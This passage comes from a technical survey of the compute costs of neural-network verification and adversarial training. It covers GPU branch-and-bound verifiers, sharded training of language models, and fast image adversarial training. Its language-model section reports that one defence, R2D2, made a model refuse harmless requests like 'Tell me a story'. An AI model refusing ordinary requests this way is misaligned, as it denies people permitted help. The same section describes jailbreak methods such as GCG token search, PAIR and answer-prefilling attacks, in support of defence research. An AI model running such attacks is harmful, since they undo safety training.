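By average time per problem, the best version of β-CROWN was 20, 37 and 483 times as fast as BaBSR on the three networks. Each unsolved problem counts as one hour, which heavily affects these averages. On the Base network, three unsolved problems account for 91% of β-CROWN's total time, and the other 97 averaged about 11 seconds.

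Hardware explains only part of the speed-up. With the same splitting rule on the Base network, β-CROWN processed about 5,200 times as many subproblems per second as BaBSR, but the average time fell only tenfold because β-CROWN processed 500 times as many subproblems in total. Part of that increase comes from unsolved problems, where a faster verifier processes more subproblems within the one-hour limit. The better splitting rule then nearly halved the average time by reducing the number of subproblems.

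Xu and colleagues had found a similar pattern on a harder set of problems. Their verifier was 35 times as fast as BaBSR on the Deep network but only 4.5 times as fast on the hardest problems for the Base network, where it processed 52 times as many subproblems and still left 13% unsolved.

### The 2026 verification competition

GPU verifiers using branch and bound also took the top places in the latest annual competition, held in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each team chose one of three rented machines of similar cost, two with a single GPU and one with more processor cores but no GPU.

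The main track had 24 sets of problems. The best tool on each set received 100 points, so the maximum was 2,400. α,β-CROWN, which builds on β-CROWN, won with 2,344.0 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6 and PyRAT with 1,813.6. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

The three tools that ran without a GPU came ninth, eleventh and twelfth. They also used different methods, and one was a deliberately simple baseline, so their ranking does not show how much the hardware mattered. No machine had more than one GPU, so the competition did not test how well verification scales across several.

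### Why more GPUs do not remove the exponential worst case

A network with k unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ᵏ subproblems, so doubling the number of GPUs allows only one more level of splitting in the same time. If one GPU bounds 2,000 subproblems per second, roughly β-CROWN's rate on the Base network, it can bound 7.2 million in an hour, enough to cover every combination of active and inactive states for about 22 unstable ReLUs. A thousand GPUs with perfect scaling would cover about 32. Verifiers can handle larger networks only because good bounds let them discard most combinations without examining them.

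No known verification method avoids exponential growth in running time in every case. One of the competition's problem sets, SAT ReLU, turns logical formulas into small ReLU networks, so that the network has a counterexample exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such formula quickly. Deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do it quickly in all cases. Using M processors can divide the running time by at most about M, which does not cancel exponential growth.

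Hard cases also occur in networks trained to be easy to verify. For another problem set, Konstantin Kaulen trained six such networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 runs reached the limit. These runs alone took about 830 hours. Splitting the images among many GPUs could shorten the total time, but an image that needs a million times as many subproblems would remain undecided.

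Undecided images can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. With changes of at most 2 colour levels on CIFAR-10, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of the images undecided, and a wider version had 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. The true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wider one, so either could be more robust.

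## Adversarial training of language models that span several devices

Data parallelism requires every GPU to hold a full copy of the model, but a large language model that fits on one GPU in use may not fit during training. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB, well within the memory of an 80 GB Nvidia A100 GPU. Ordinary mixed-precision training with the Adam optimiser needs about 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit copy of the weight and 8 for Adam's two running averages. The same model then needs about 112 GB, plus memory for the activations, the intermediate outputs used in the backward pass.

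Sharded training divides these numbers among the devices, so each GPU permanently stores only a share of every layer. When the forward pass reaches a layer, the GPUs send each other their shares, compute the layer's output for their own examples, and discard the weights they received. They collect the weights again for the backward pass. When they update the model, they also average the weight gradients, and each GPU keeps only the part for its own share.

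### Exchanges during every attack step

A simple count shows how much an attack adds. Let P be the size of all the weights. An attack step collects every layer twice, once in each direction, so each GPU receives about 2P. The final pass also averages the gradients and needs about 3P. With K attack steps, the volume per update is

$$V_{\text{sharded}} = (2K + 3)\,P, \qquad V_{\text{data parallel}} = 2P$$

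Plain data parallelism needs only 2P for any K, because its single all-reduce comes after the attack. The table applies both formulas to a hypothetical model with 7 billion weights in 32 layers, assuming the GPUs have enough memory for either method.

| Attack steps (K) | Data parallelism (GB per update) | Sharded training (GB per update) | Layer exchanges in sharded training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 42 | 96 |
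| 1 | 28 | 70 | 160 |
| 10 | 28 | 322 | 736 |

At 25 GB per second, transferring 322 GB takes about 13 seconds and transferring 28 GB takes about one. The GPUs can hide part of this time by collecting the next layer while they compute the current one. Unlike in data parallelism, extra attack steps don't reduce communication's share of the work, because every step requires its own exchanges. These volumes are calculated, not measured.

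Because the weights don't change during an attack, a GPU with 14 GB to spare can collect the whole 16-bit model once, keep it for all K steps and the final pass, and shard only the gradients and the optimiser states. This brings the communication volume back to 2P. For a model with 70 billion weights, the copy would take up 140 GB, too much for an 80 GB card.

Tensor parallelism, another way to divide a model, leaves the weights in place and splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so the GPUs exchange activations rather than weights. It typically needs two exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. With 32 layers, ten attack steps and one training step, that makes 1,408 exchanges per update. Keeping data from one step to the next doesn't reduce this number, because the activations change whenever the attack changes the input.

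### Searching over tokens

An attacker usually tries to make a language model produce harmful text that its developers trained it not to write. A prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, so an attacker cannot change a prompt by a tiny amount the way PGD changes a photograph.

In each round of a token search, the program runs the model on many altered versions of a prompt and keeps one as the starting point for the next. The GPU can score the candidates within a round in parallel, but the rounds must run one after another.

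*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks on language models and defences against them, introduced R2D2, a training method that uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) search to find adversarial prompts. GCG took 20 minutes on one A100 to produce a single prompt for a model with 7 billion weights. Like the "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues, on which it draws, R2D2 avoids starting afresh at every update. It keeps a pool of 180 prompts and improves them throughout training. Each update picks eight prompts, runs five more rounds of search against the current weights, and trains the model to refuse the resulting prompts. R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool every 50 updates to keep it varied.

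Training took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model of similar size. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

### Continuous changes to embeddings

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Continuous adversarial training shifts these numbers directly with PGD, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the method's efficiency to this. The shifted embeddings generally don't match any real text, so the defence is useful only if robustness to them extends to real prompts.

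Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, tested this on five models with 2 to 7 billion weights. They used ten attack steps per example and compared the computation with R2D2's on a single A100. The last row of the table gives their time per update divided by their batch size.

| | R2D2 | Continuous attack |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per adversarial example | 2,565 | 10 |
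| Backward passes per adversarial example | 5 | 10 |
| Batch size | 256 | 64 |
| Seconds per update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 |
| Seconds per example | 6.1 | 0.05 |

By these figures, R2D2 takes about 122 times as long per example, close to the 128.5-fold difference in the number of passes. Xhonneux and colleagues also report that R2D2 needs 299 times as much computation as their method over a whole training run. This figure is less certain because it assumes 2,000 updates for R2D2, whereas *HarmBench* gives 500, and because some of the listed totals do not match the batch sizes and numbers of updates beside them.

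The token search suits parallel hardware well, which pass counts also fail to show. R2D2's 2,565 forward passes come in five rounds of 513, and most passes in each round score independent candidates. With enough GPUs, each round would take only three passes in sequence: one forward and one backward to find promising changes, and one forward to score all the candidates. Five rounds would take 15 passes in sequence, compared with 20 for the continuous attack. More hardware could therefore remove most of R2D2's disadvantage in running time, though it would not reduce the computation R2D2 needs.

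The same holds for communication in sharded training. Each time the GPUs gather a layer's weights, they can use them for every candidate in the batch, so R2D2's five rounds would need about 15P of communication if all the candidates fit in memory, compared with 20P for ten continuous steps. Over a slow network, the continuous attack would be far more likely to leave the GPUs waiting, because it does so little arithmetic per exchange.

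Xhonneux and colleagues reduced the memory needed by storing each of the model's weights in four bits and training only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to its layers. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model then take up 3.5 GB and those of a 70-billion-parameter model 35 GB, so even the larger model could fit on one 80 GB card with some room for activations. They did not try models that large because they lacked the computing power. Their experiments took at least 1,904 GPU-hours in total.

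Robustness carried over to real prompts. The PAIR attack succeeded on 10% of harmful requests after continuous training and on 40% after R2D2, though the test had only 40 requests. The R2D2 model also refused harmless requests phrased like its training data, including "Tell me a story". Reducing the training attack to one step gave comparable robustness with a slightly greater loss of usefulness.

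### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training attacks further into the model by changing the activations between layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) expected this to work better because deeper layers represent more abstract features of the text. They used PGD to push the activations at four layers towards a harmful answer, then trained the model to refuse anyway. In the jailbreak experiments, they also attacked the embeddings.

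The combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure for Llama 2 7B Chat. It used over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their pass count ignores batching and parallel devices. This probably explains much of the difference, because a GPU can score R2D2's candidates much faster in a batch than one by one. R2D2 ran on eight A100 or H100 GPUs and the other methods on one, and every training run took less than 12 hours, so R2D2 used at most 96 GPU-hours and the combined method no more than about three.

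The team also trained Llama 3 8B, a newer model. Attacks that supply the beginning of a harmful answer succeeded 48.8% of the time on the original model, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after latent adversarial training. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The attack success rates may be too high, because the automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successful, but the team still found jailbreaks by hand.

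### Cutting memory with a low-rank defence

Each step of a latent attack still runs through most of the model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, from July 2026, attributes about two thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training to an eight-step attack. Its method, LAT-ReFT, reduces the computation for both the attack and the weight update.

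LAT-ReFT freezes the original model and trains a small module that corrects the activations at one layer. The module has on average 0.0118% as many weights as the model, so training needs almost no memory for weight gradients or Adam's running averages. LAT-ReFT computes the attack on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing the least important quarter of the neurons in the MLP blocks, and then applies it to the full model. The MLP blocks hold about two thirds of the original model's weights.

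LAT-ReFT needed 29.6% fewer arithmetic operations per step than latent adversarial training of all weights, on average over three models. The team measured time and memory for two of these models on Nvidia H200 GPUs.

| Model | Operations saved per step | Time saved per step | Peak memory before | Peak memory after | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 31.5% | 31.8% | 25.39 GB | 11.01 GB | 56.6% |
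| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.0% | 12.7% | 56.44 GB | 14.77 GB | 73.8% |

The larger model saved more operations but less time. The researchers attribute this to overheads such as kernel launches and synchronisation, which also leave a GPU idle during attacks on small batches of photographs.

For models near the limit of one GPU, saving memory may matter more than saving time. If memory grew in proportion to the number of weights, latent adversarial training of an 8-billion-weight model would need roughly 140 GB, and LAT-ReFT less than 40 GB. LAT-ReFT could then run on one 80 GB GPU, with no communication between GPUs. If the model still had to be sharded, the smaller copy would reduce communication during the attack by only about a sixth.

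The saving usually came with a loss of robustness. All the tests used classifiers built on language models rather than chatbots. On IMDB, a task that asks whether a film review is positive, GCG succeeded more often against LAT-ReFT for every model:

| Model and task | GCG success, latent adversarial training | GCG success, LAT-ReFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IMDB | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, IMDB | 10% | 26% |
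| Pythia-1.4B, IMDB | 14% | 33% |
| Pythia-1.4B, spam detection | 29% | 8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, PasswordMatch | 88% | 52% |

LAT-ReFT did better on spam detection and on PasswordMatch, where the classifier must decide whether two strings in a prompt are the same. R2D2 did far better than either method on PasswordMatch, with a GCG success rate of 4%, perhaps because it trains on real changes to tokens. The test attack ran for only ten rounds on 100 examples per task, so a longer search might have broken more of the classifiers.

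LAT-ReFT also cannot reduce the compute used for its training attacks by much without weakening the defence. On IMDB with Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 26% of the time when LAT-ReFT computed its training attacks on the full model, 33% when it removed a quarter of the MLP neurons, and 89% when it removed half.

### How defence compute grows with model size

Larger models need more computation per pass, but they may also need fewer adversarial examples. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied this in two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion weights. The study mainly used classification tasks, because small models cannot answer open-ended questions well enough for a fair comparison.

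Larger models were not always more robust. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. During adversarial training, larger models reached a given robustness with fewer examples but more computation.

Howe and colleagues also compared the computation available to attackers and defenders. At every model size they studied, attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggested that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continued.

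Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed their Pythia data in October 2026 to estimate how fast the defender's costs grow. He preregistered the study, which means he recorded his methods and decision rule before examining the results. For a model with N weights, he fitted

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}$$

where B is the computation needed to bring GCG's success rate to 10% or less, including the search for adversarial examples. The success rate had to stay there at the next checkpoint, and accuracy before the attack could not drop by more than two percentage points.

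An exponent α of 1 would mean that a model ten times as large needs ten times as much defence compute. All the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute also grows in proportion to N. With α below 1, the defence takes a smaller share of total compute as models grow.

| Task | Exponent α | 95% interval | Interval adjusted for eight analyses | Defence compute for a model ten times as large |
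|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam detection (main task) | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 4.0 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.02 to 0.68 | 2.2 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.62 | 2.5 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.93 | 3.1 times |

The WordLength task is to decide which of two words is longer. Canale classed it as undetermined because the adjusted interval did not lie entirely below 0.9, as the preregistered rule required for evidence that scale helps. On spam detection, the defence used about 0.3% of the original training compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

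Howe and colleagues found that larger models use compute less efficiently in adversarial training. Larger models need more compute in total, but the amount grows more slowly than model size. For spam detection, the number of training examples needed fell as N to the power −0.42, where N is model size, so a model ten times as large needed about 38% as many. This favours parallel hardware, because the larger model does more work in each pass and needs fewer sequential updates.

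The exponents may be too low because the training recipe changed with model size. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only 5, and strengthened the attack more slowly for small models. Defending the small models therefore probably took more computation than necessary. Among the four smallest models, which shared a recipe, the estimated exponent for spam detection was 0.25, but its interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, was too wide to show whether the changing recipe had lowered the exponents.

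The result also depends on the attack used in training. Every spam model reached the target when it trained on GCG examples. When the models trained on random token changes, none reached it on any of the four tasks, and GCG's lowest success rates were between 15% and 35%. Training and testing with GCG may make the defence look more general than it is.

Canale's largest model had 2.6 billion weights. By the estimate of 16 bytes per weight, its full training state takes up about 42 GB, which fits on one A100. His measure counts arithmetic but not time spent waiting for other devices, so the running time for a model that needs sharding could grow faster than these exponents suggest.

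## Whether faster training gives more robustness for the same compute

Because a cluster spends part of its time waiting, a defence can look efficient by one measure of compute and wasteful by another.

### Three measures that can disagree

Let A be a model's robust accuracy under a named attack. Training takes F floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications) and runs for T hours on M GPUs. Three ratios then describe what the compute achieved:

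$$\frac{A}{F}\ \text{(per FLOP)}, \qquad \frac{A}{MT}\ \text{(per GPU-hour)}, \qquad \frac{A}{T}\ \text{(per hour of running time)}$$

If P is the number of FLOPs a GPU can perform in an hour at full speed, and u is the share of that speed it actually reaches, then F = uPMT. It follows that

$$\frac{A}{MT} = uP\,\frac{A}{F}$$

Splitting the same updates over more GPUs changes neither A nor F, so robustness per FLOP stays the same. But the GPUs wait for each other and fixed overheads take up more of their time, which usually lowers u and therefore robustness per GPU-hour. Using idle GPU time raises both. AttackRider made training 3.4 times as fast on the same four GPUs with no loss of AutoAttack accuracy, so it raised robustness per GPU-hour 3.4-fold.

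These ratios are useful only for comparing models of similar robustness. A model that reaches 20% robust accuracy after one GPU-hour gets 20 points per GPU-hour, while one that reaches 50% after ten gets 5, although most people would prefer the second. When robustness differs a lot, it is better to compare the GPU-hours needed to reach the same robust accuracy, or the robust accuracy reached in the same number of GPU-hours.

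### The DAT runs in GPU-hours

The ImageNet runs of Zhang and colleagues, who developed DAT for large batches, show how the measures can give conflicting results. All four models scored within 1.5 points of each other under AutoAttack. The table uses passes over the training set as a proxy for FLOPs. Training for 30 epochs takes 150 passes with four attack steps and 60 with one.

| Training | GPUs | AutoAttack accuracy | Hours | GPU-hours | Points per pass | Points per GPU-hour | Points per hour |
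|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, small batch | 6 | 37.46% | 50.2 | 301 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| Four steps, DAT | 36 | 36.04% | 16.3 | 588 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 2.2 |
| One step, small batch | 6 | 37.18% | 12.9 | 77 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 2.9 |
| One step, DAT | 36 | 36.02% | 9.2 | 333 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 3.9 |

Single-step training on 36 GPUs gives the most robustness per hour, but it comes third per GPU-hour, just behind four-step training on six GPUs.

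Single-step training on six GPUs finished three and a half hours sooner than four-step training on 36 and used 511 fewer GPU-hours. Dropping three attack steps therefore helped more than adding 30 GPUs for someone interested only in robustness.

This comparison depends on the slow network. On the fast one, if computing time stayed the same, single-step training on 36 GPUs would have taken about 2.2 hours and used about 80 GPU-hours, nearly the same number as on six GPUs.

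The number of passes is also only a rough guide to training time. Single-step training makes two fifths as many passes as four-step training, but it took a quarter of the time on six GPUs. The two programs probably differed in other ways.

### "Free" training

The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues trains on every batch m times in a row and combines each attack step with a weight update. Each new batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous one. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results against a 20-step PGD attack.

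| Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD, K = 7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training matched seven-step PGD in about a seventh of the time. Five runs gave similar results. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a robust accuracy of 46.13% for a similar network. More repeats made the model more robust up to m = 8 but lowered its accuracy on unchanged images.

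On ImageNet, free training took two days on four P100 GPUs, or about 192 GPU-hours, and reached 40% accuracy under PGD. The earlier ImageNet runs took thousands of GPU-hours, but they trained against attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class, so the robustness figures are not comparable.

Free training loses part of its advantage on a cluster. It updates the weights on every pass, so every pass needs an all-reduce, whereas seven-step PGD needs only one for every eight passes. In the earlier invented example, free training's advantage over seven-step PGD would shrink from eightfold on one GPU to 2.4-fold on eight.

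### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues pointed out that free training still took more than ten hours on CIFAR-10, while ordinary training could take minutes. Their single-step method resets the perturbation for every batch and needs far fewer epochs. Kaufmann and colleagues later ran it 30 times on CIFAR-10 without half precision or early stopping. Training took 30 minutes on average, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.59%, with a standard deviation of 0.27 points.

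Other single-step runs have failed completely. Teymourian and colleagues describe catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero within a few epochs while accuracy under the single-step training attack climbs rapidly. The training loss therefore looks normal. In robust overfitting, by contrast, robust accuracy declines gradually, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025).

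The network has learned to defeat one particular attack. A single-step attack computes the gradient once and takes one step, which relies on the loss continuing to rise in that direction. If the network's loss instead rises briefly and then falls, the step ends at an image that doesn't fool the network. A multi-step attack can still find the images in between that do.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few adversarial examples have a lower loss than their original images shortly before the collapse, which serves as an early warning. Its remedy, AAER, penalises such examples with almost no extra computation.

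Researchers have not settled on one cause of the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor attack, in which a model learns to react to a hidden trigger. The cross-class study found that the collapsed network had lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the weights.

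Most remedies change the starting noise, adapt the step size to each image, penalise a distorted loss or start from perturbations saved earlier in training. Some add so much computation that they cancel most of the time saved by taking one step.

### Twenty methods under the same conditions

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than 20 methods using the same networks, training settings and data. They trained each model for 100 epochs with batches of 128 and three random seeds. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy and training time for some of the methods on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

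| Method | Main idea | CIFAR-10 | Minutes | TinyImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT-WA | PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 117 | 19.77% | 476 |
| PGD-AT | PGD | 44.33% | 116 | 17.04% | 476 |
| NuAT | penalty on inconsistent outputs | 50.10% | 49 | 10.20% | 255 |
| LIET | removes label information | 49.99% | 43 | 19.88% | 191 |
| FGSM-PGI | starts from saved perturbations | 49.89% | 44 | 19.55% | 187 |
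| FGSM-RS-CS | smoother convergence | 48.64% | 30 | 18.74% | 167 |
| GradAlign | penalty on misaligned gradients | 47.99% | 94 | 17.87% | 599 |
| N-FGSM | stronger starting noise | 47.77% | 32 | 18.79% | 136 |
| Free training | reuses each backward pass | 44.34% | 33 | 13.51% | 138 |
| FGSM-RS | random start, as in Wong and colleagues | 43.09% | 32 | 16.33% | 135 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less compute. The single-step methods surpass only the version of PGD training without weight averaging, a technique that keeps a running average of the weights and uses it as the final model. Pan and Yao say that they applied weight averaging to every method, but the separate entry for PGD-AT-WA suggests that plain PGD-AT was trained without it.

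The best single-step methods are about as robust as PGD with averaged weights. None was more robust on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and LIET's lead of 0.11 points on TinyImageNet is within the variation between seeds. Pan and Yao also helped to develop LIET. However, LIET took well under half the time on both datasets in the table, so it gave much more robustness per GPU-hour.

Weight averaging itself gave even more robustness for the compute it added. It raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 by six points and added about 1% to the running time, whereas GradAlign took three times as long as FGSM-RS and gained five points.

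Saving perturbations takes memory instead of time. FGSM-PGI used up to 18.6 GB on TinyImageNet, while FGSM-RS used 4.6 GB. Several GPUs could split the saved perturbations, provided each image always went to the same GPU. Most training programs shuffle images across devices every epoch, so this would need a change to the data loader.

### The cost of unreliable training

Some of the averages include failed runs. ELLE, which penalises a curved loss, had a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 32.46% on CIFAR-10 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. If two of the runs had equal accuracy, they reached about 47% and the third only about 3%. The same calculation for the 50-step PGD attack gives about 52% for the two good runs and 37% for the bad one. A developer who tested the failed model only with PGD could have mistaken it for a fairly robust one.

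Training probably failed more often than the benchmark's results show. For each run, Pan and Yao kept the version of the network that did best under a ten-step PGD attack on held-out images. A run that collapsed halfway through was therefore scored on its accuracy before the collapse. This is sensible, but it requires regular multi-step attacks during training. Attacking 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images after every epoch would add about 10% to the computation for single-step training and about 2% for ten-step PGD training.

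Failed runs also raise the expected cost. If a share q of runs fails and the developer repeats each failure from the start, one successful model costs on average

$$\frac{C}{1-q}$$

where C is the cost of one run. FGSM-RS took 32 minutes on CIFAR-10 and PGD-AT-WA took 117, so FGSM-RS would remain the cheaper of the two until almost three quarters of its runs failed. With spare GPUs, a developer could start several runs at once and keep the best, which would cost more GPU-hours but no extra time.

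### What the saved time can buy

A developer who switches to a faster method can use the compute saved for a stronger attack, more data or a larger network. Adding attack steps beyond the first few improves robustness little. In the DAT experiments, four-step training on six GPUs used almost four times as many GPU-hours as single-step training and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.3 points.

Data matters more, at least for small datasets. Kaufmann and colleagues discarded training images at random early in single-step training on CIFAR-10. Dropping 20% of the images cut training time by 15% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.59% to 39.63%. Dropping 60% cut training time by almost half and lowered accuracy to 33.54%.

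The most robust CIFAR-10 models combine large networks with large numbers of artificial images. The table shows the computation used to train five models with a ten-step attack. The first three models come from *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026), and the other two come from Bartoldson and colleagues. The two numbers in each network's name give its depth and relative width.

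| Network | Epochs | Artificial images | Training FLOPs | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 400 | 1 million | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 58.28% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 400 | 1 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 61.60% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 20 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 64.40% |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 3,000 | 150 million | 2 × 10²⁰ | 71.41% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 10,000 | 500 million | over 10²¹ | 73.71% |

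The first four FLOP figures are the FLOPs of one forward pass multiplied by 27 and by the number of images processed, a rule that Stalder and colleagues took from Bartoldson and colleagues. An epoch here means 50,000 images. Ordinary training takes about three times as many FLOPs as a forward pass, so under this rule adversarial training takes about nine times as many as ordinary training. The figure for the largest network comes from Habibi and colleagues.

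Each row takes roughly six times as much computation as the one above it, and robust accuracy rises by two to seven points. The seven-point jump partly reflects the change of research group, since Stalder and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published accuracies of earlier models. They fitted a line to the earlier work:

$$A = 4.21\,\log_{10} F - 14.98$$

Ten times as much computation therefore adds about four points. At that rate, going from 73.71% to 80% would take about 30 times as much computation, or over 3 × 10²² FLOPs.

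Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws that predict robustness from network size, the amount of training data and the quality of artificial images. They found that earlier leading models had balanced these badly, and beat the previous record with 20% fewer training FLOPs. But their laws predict that robustness levels off near 90% as compute grows. They estimate a similar limit for people, because some attacked images no longer clearly show their original class. Habibi and colleagues summarise this as meaning that further progress depends on better training methods and networks rather than on scale alone.

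High scores from training on artificial data may also be somewhat too optimistic. Pan and Yao banned such data from their benchmark because hundreds of millions of generated images can blur the boundary between training and test data.

AdvXL, which Zeyu Wang and colleagues introduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), reduces the compute needed to scale up adversarial training on larger photographs. Most of the training uses shrunken images and weak attacks, and a short final stage uses full-size images and stronger attacks. Halving an image's height and width cuts the work per pass to about a quarter, and replacing three attack steps with one halves the number of passes. Together, these changes would cut the work per image to about an eighth. Wang and colleagues used the saved compute to train very large networks on web-scale image collections.

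### A cheaper record under the wrong attack

Stalder and colleagues claim a much larger gain in efficiency. Before an image enters the network, they add random noise and then repeatedly apply a bilateral filter, which smooths the image but preserves edges. The network trains on these processed images using ordinary PGD attacks. Ten rounds of filtering use less than 0.01% of the FLOPs of a forward pass through the WideResNet-82-12.

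That network reached 74.32% under standard AutoAttack, against 73.71% for the larger model of Bartoldson and colleagues, the best published model without further processing after training. It is roughly half the size of the larger model and was trained for 30% as many epochs, so its training should need only about 15% of the FLOPs. The abstract of the noise-and-filter paper gives about 35%, an error that seems to come from converting a base-10 logarithm back with a natural exponential.

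The robustness claim is weaker. A model that adds random noise needs the version of AutoAttack that averages gradients. Stalder and colleagues ran this test too, and it lowered the accuracy of every model:

| Network (epochs) | With noise and filter, standard AutoAttack | With noise and filter, averaged gradients | Remaining gain over the plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 (400) | 67.24% | 62.36% | 4.1 points |
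| WideResNet-28-10 (400) | 69.60% | 67.2% | 5.6 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 (2,400) | 73.08% | 70.9% | 6.5 points |
| WideResNet-82-12 (3,000) | 74.32% | 73.00% | 1.6 points |

At 73.00%, the best model no longer beats the larger one, which reached 73.71%. It would still be efficient if the 73.00% held up, because by the line for earlier work, that accuracy should take about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, almost four times as many as this model used.

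There are reasons to doubt that it would hold up. The version of AutoAttack for randomised models runs fewer kinds of attack than the standard one, so it is a weaker test in some respects. Stalder and colleagues also suspect that the filter partly masks the gradient. When they designed an attack that computes gradients through the filter without the noise, the unusually large gains against bigger perturbations disappeared. A gain of at least 5.5 points remained at the usual perturbation limit, but the attack ran for only ten steps. They trained each large network only once, so chance could also explain part of the smallest gain.

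Habibi and colleagues trained a randomised model without adversarial training, and measured far fewer training FLOPs than the leading adversarially trained models need. They do not treat this as a matched comparison because the networks, data and attacks all differ. The model's robustness per FLOP is also uncertain, because adversarial examples from another network lowered its accuracy more than AutoAttack did.

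### What a fair comparison should report

For the main training run, a useful report gives FLOPs, running time, the number and type of GPUs, and peak memory. If the run used several machines, the report also needs the network speed and batch sizes. It should give accuracy both on unchanged images and under an attack suited to the defence, with results from several seeds, including failed runs. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a gain of 0.06 points on MNIST from discarding data, but the standard deviation over 30 runs was more than seven points.

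The final training run can be a small part of the total compute. Stalder and colleagues used four to eight GPUs for roughly two weeks, or between 1,300 and 2,700 GPU-hours, to choose settings and test code for their smaller networks. One final training run of such a network took at most four GPU-hours. Habibi and colleagues list ten configurations of their model, with robust accuracies from 0.02% to 76.63%. Someone applying the method to new data might have to repeat much of the search for a good configuration.

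Generating artificial images also takes compute. The rule that multiplies a forward pass by 27 covers only the adversarial training, not training the image generator or producing the images. Stalder and colleagues could download their images, but a developer working with medical scans would probably have to train a generator first.

Testing can take more compute than training when training is fast. The benchmark's 100 epochs of single-step training on CIFAR-10 take about 10 million passes through the network, while AutoAttack needs about 22 million attack steps for a model with 50% robust accuracy. Ten-step PGD training takes about 54 million passes. PGD therefore needs 5.5 times as much compute for training alone, but only about 2.4 times as much when one AutoAttack test is included. If many GPUs share the images, the test adds little running time, so it barely affects robustness per hour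 even when it takes most of the GPU-hours.
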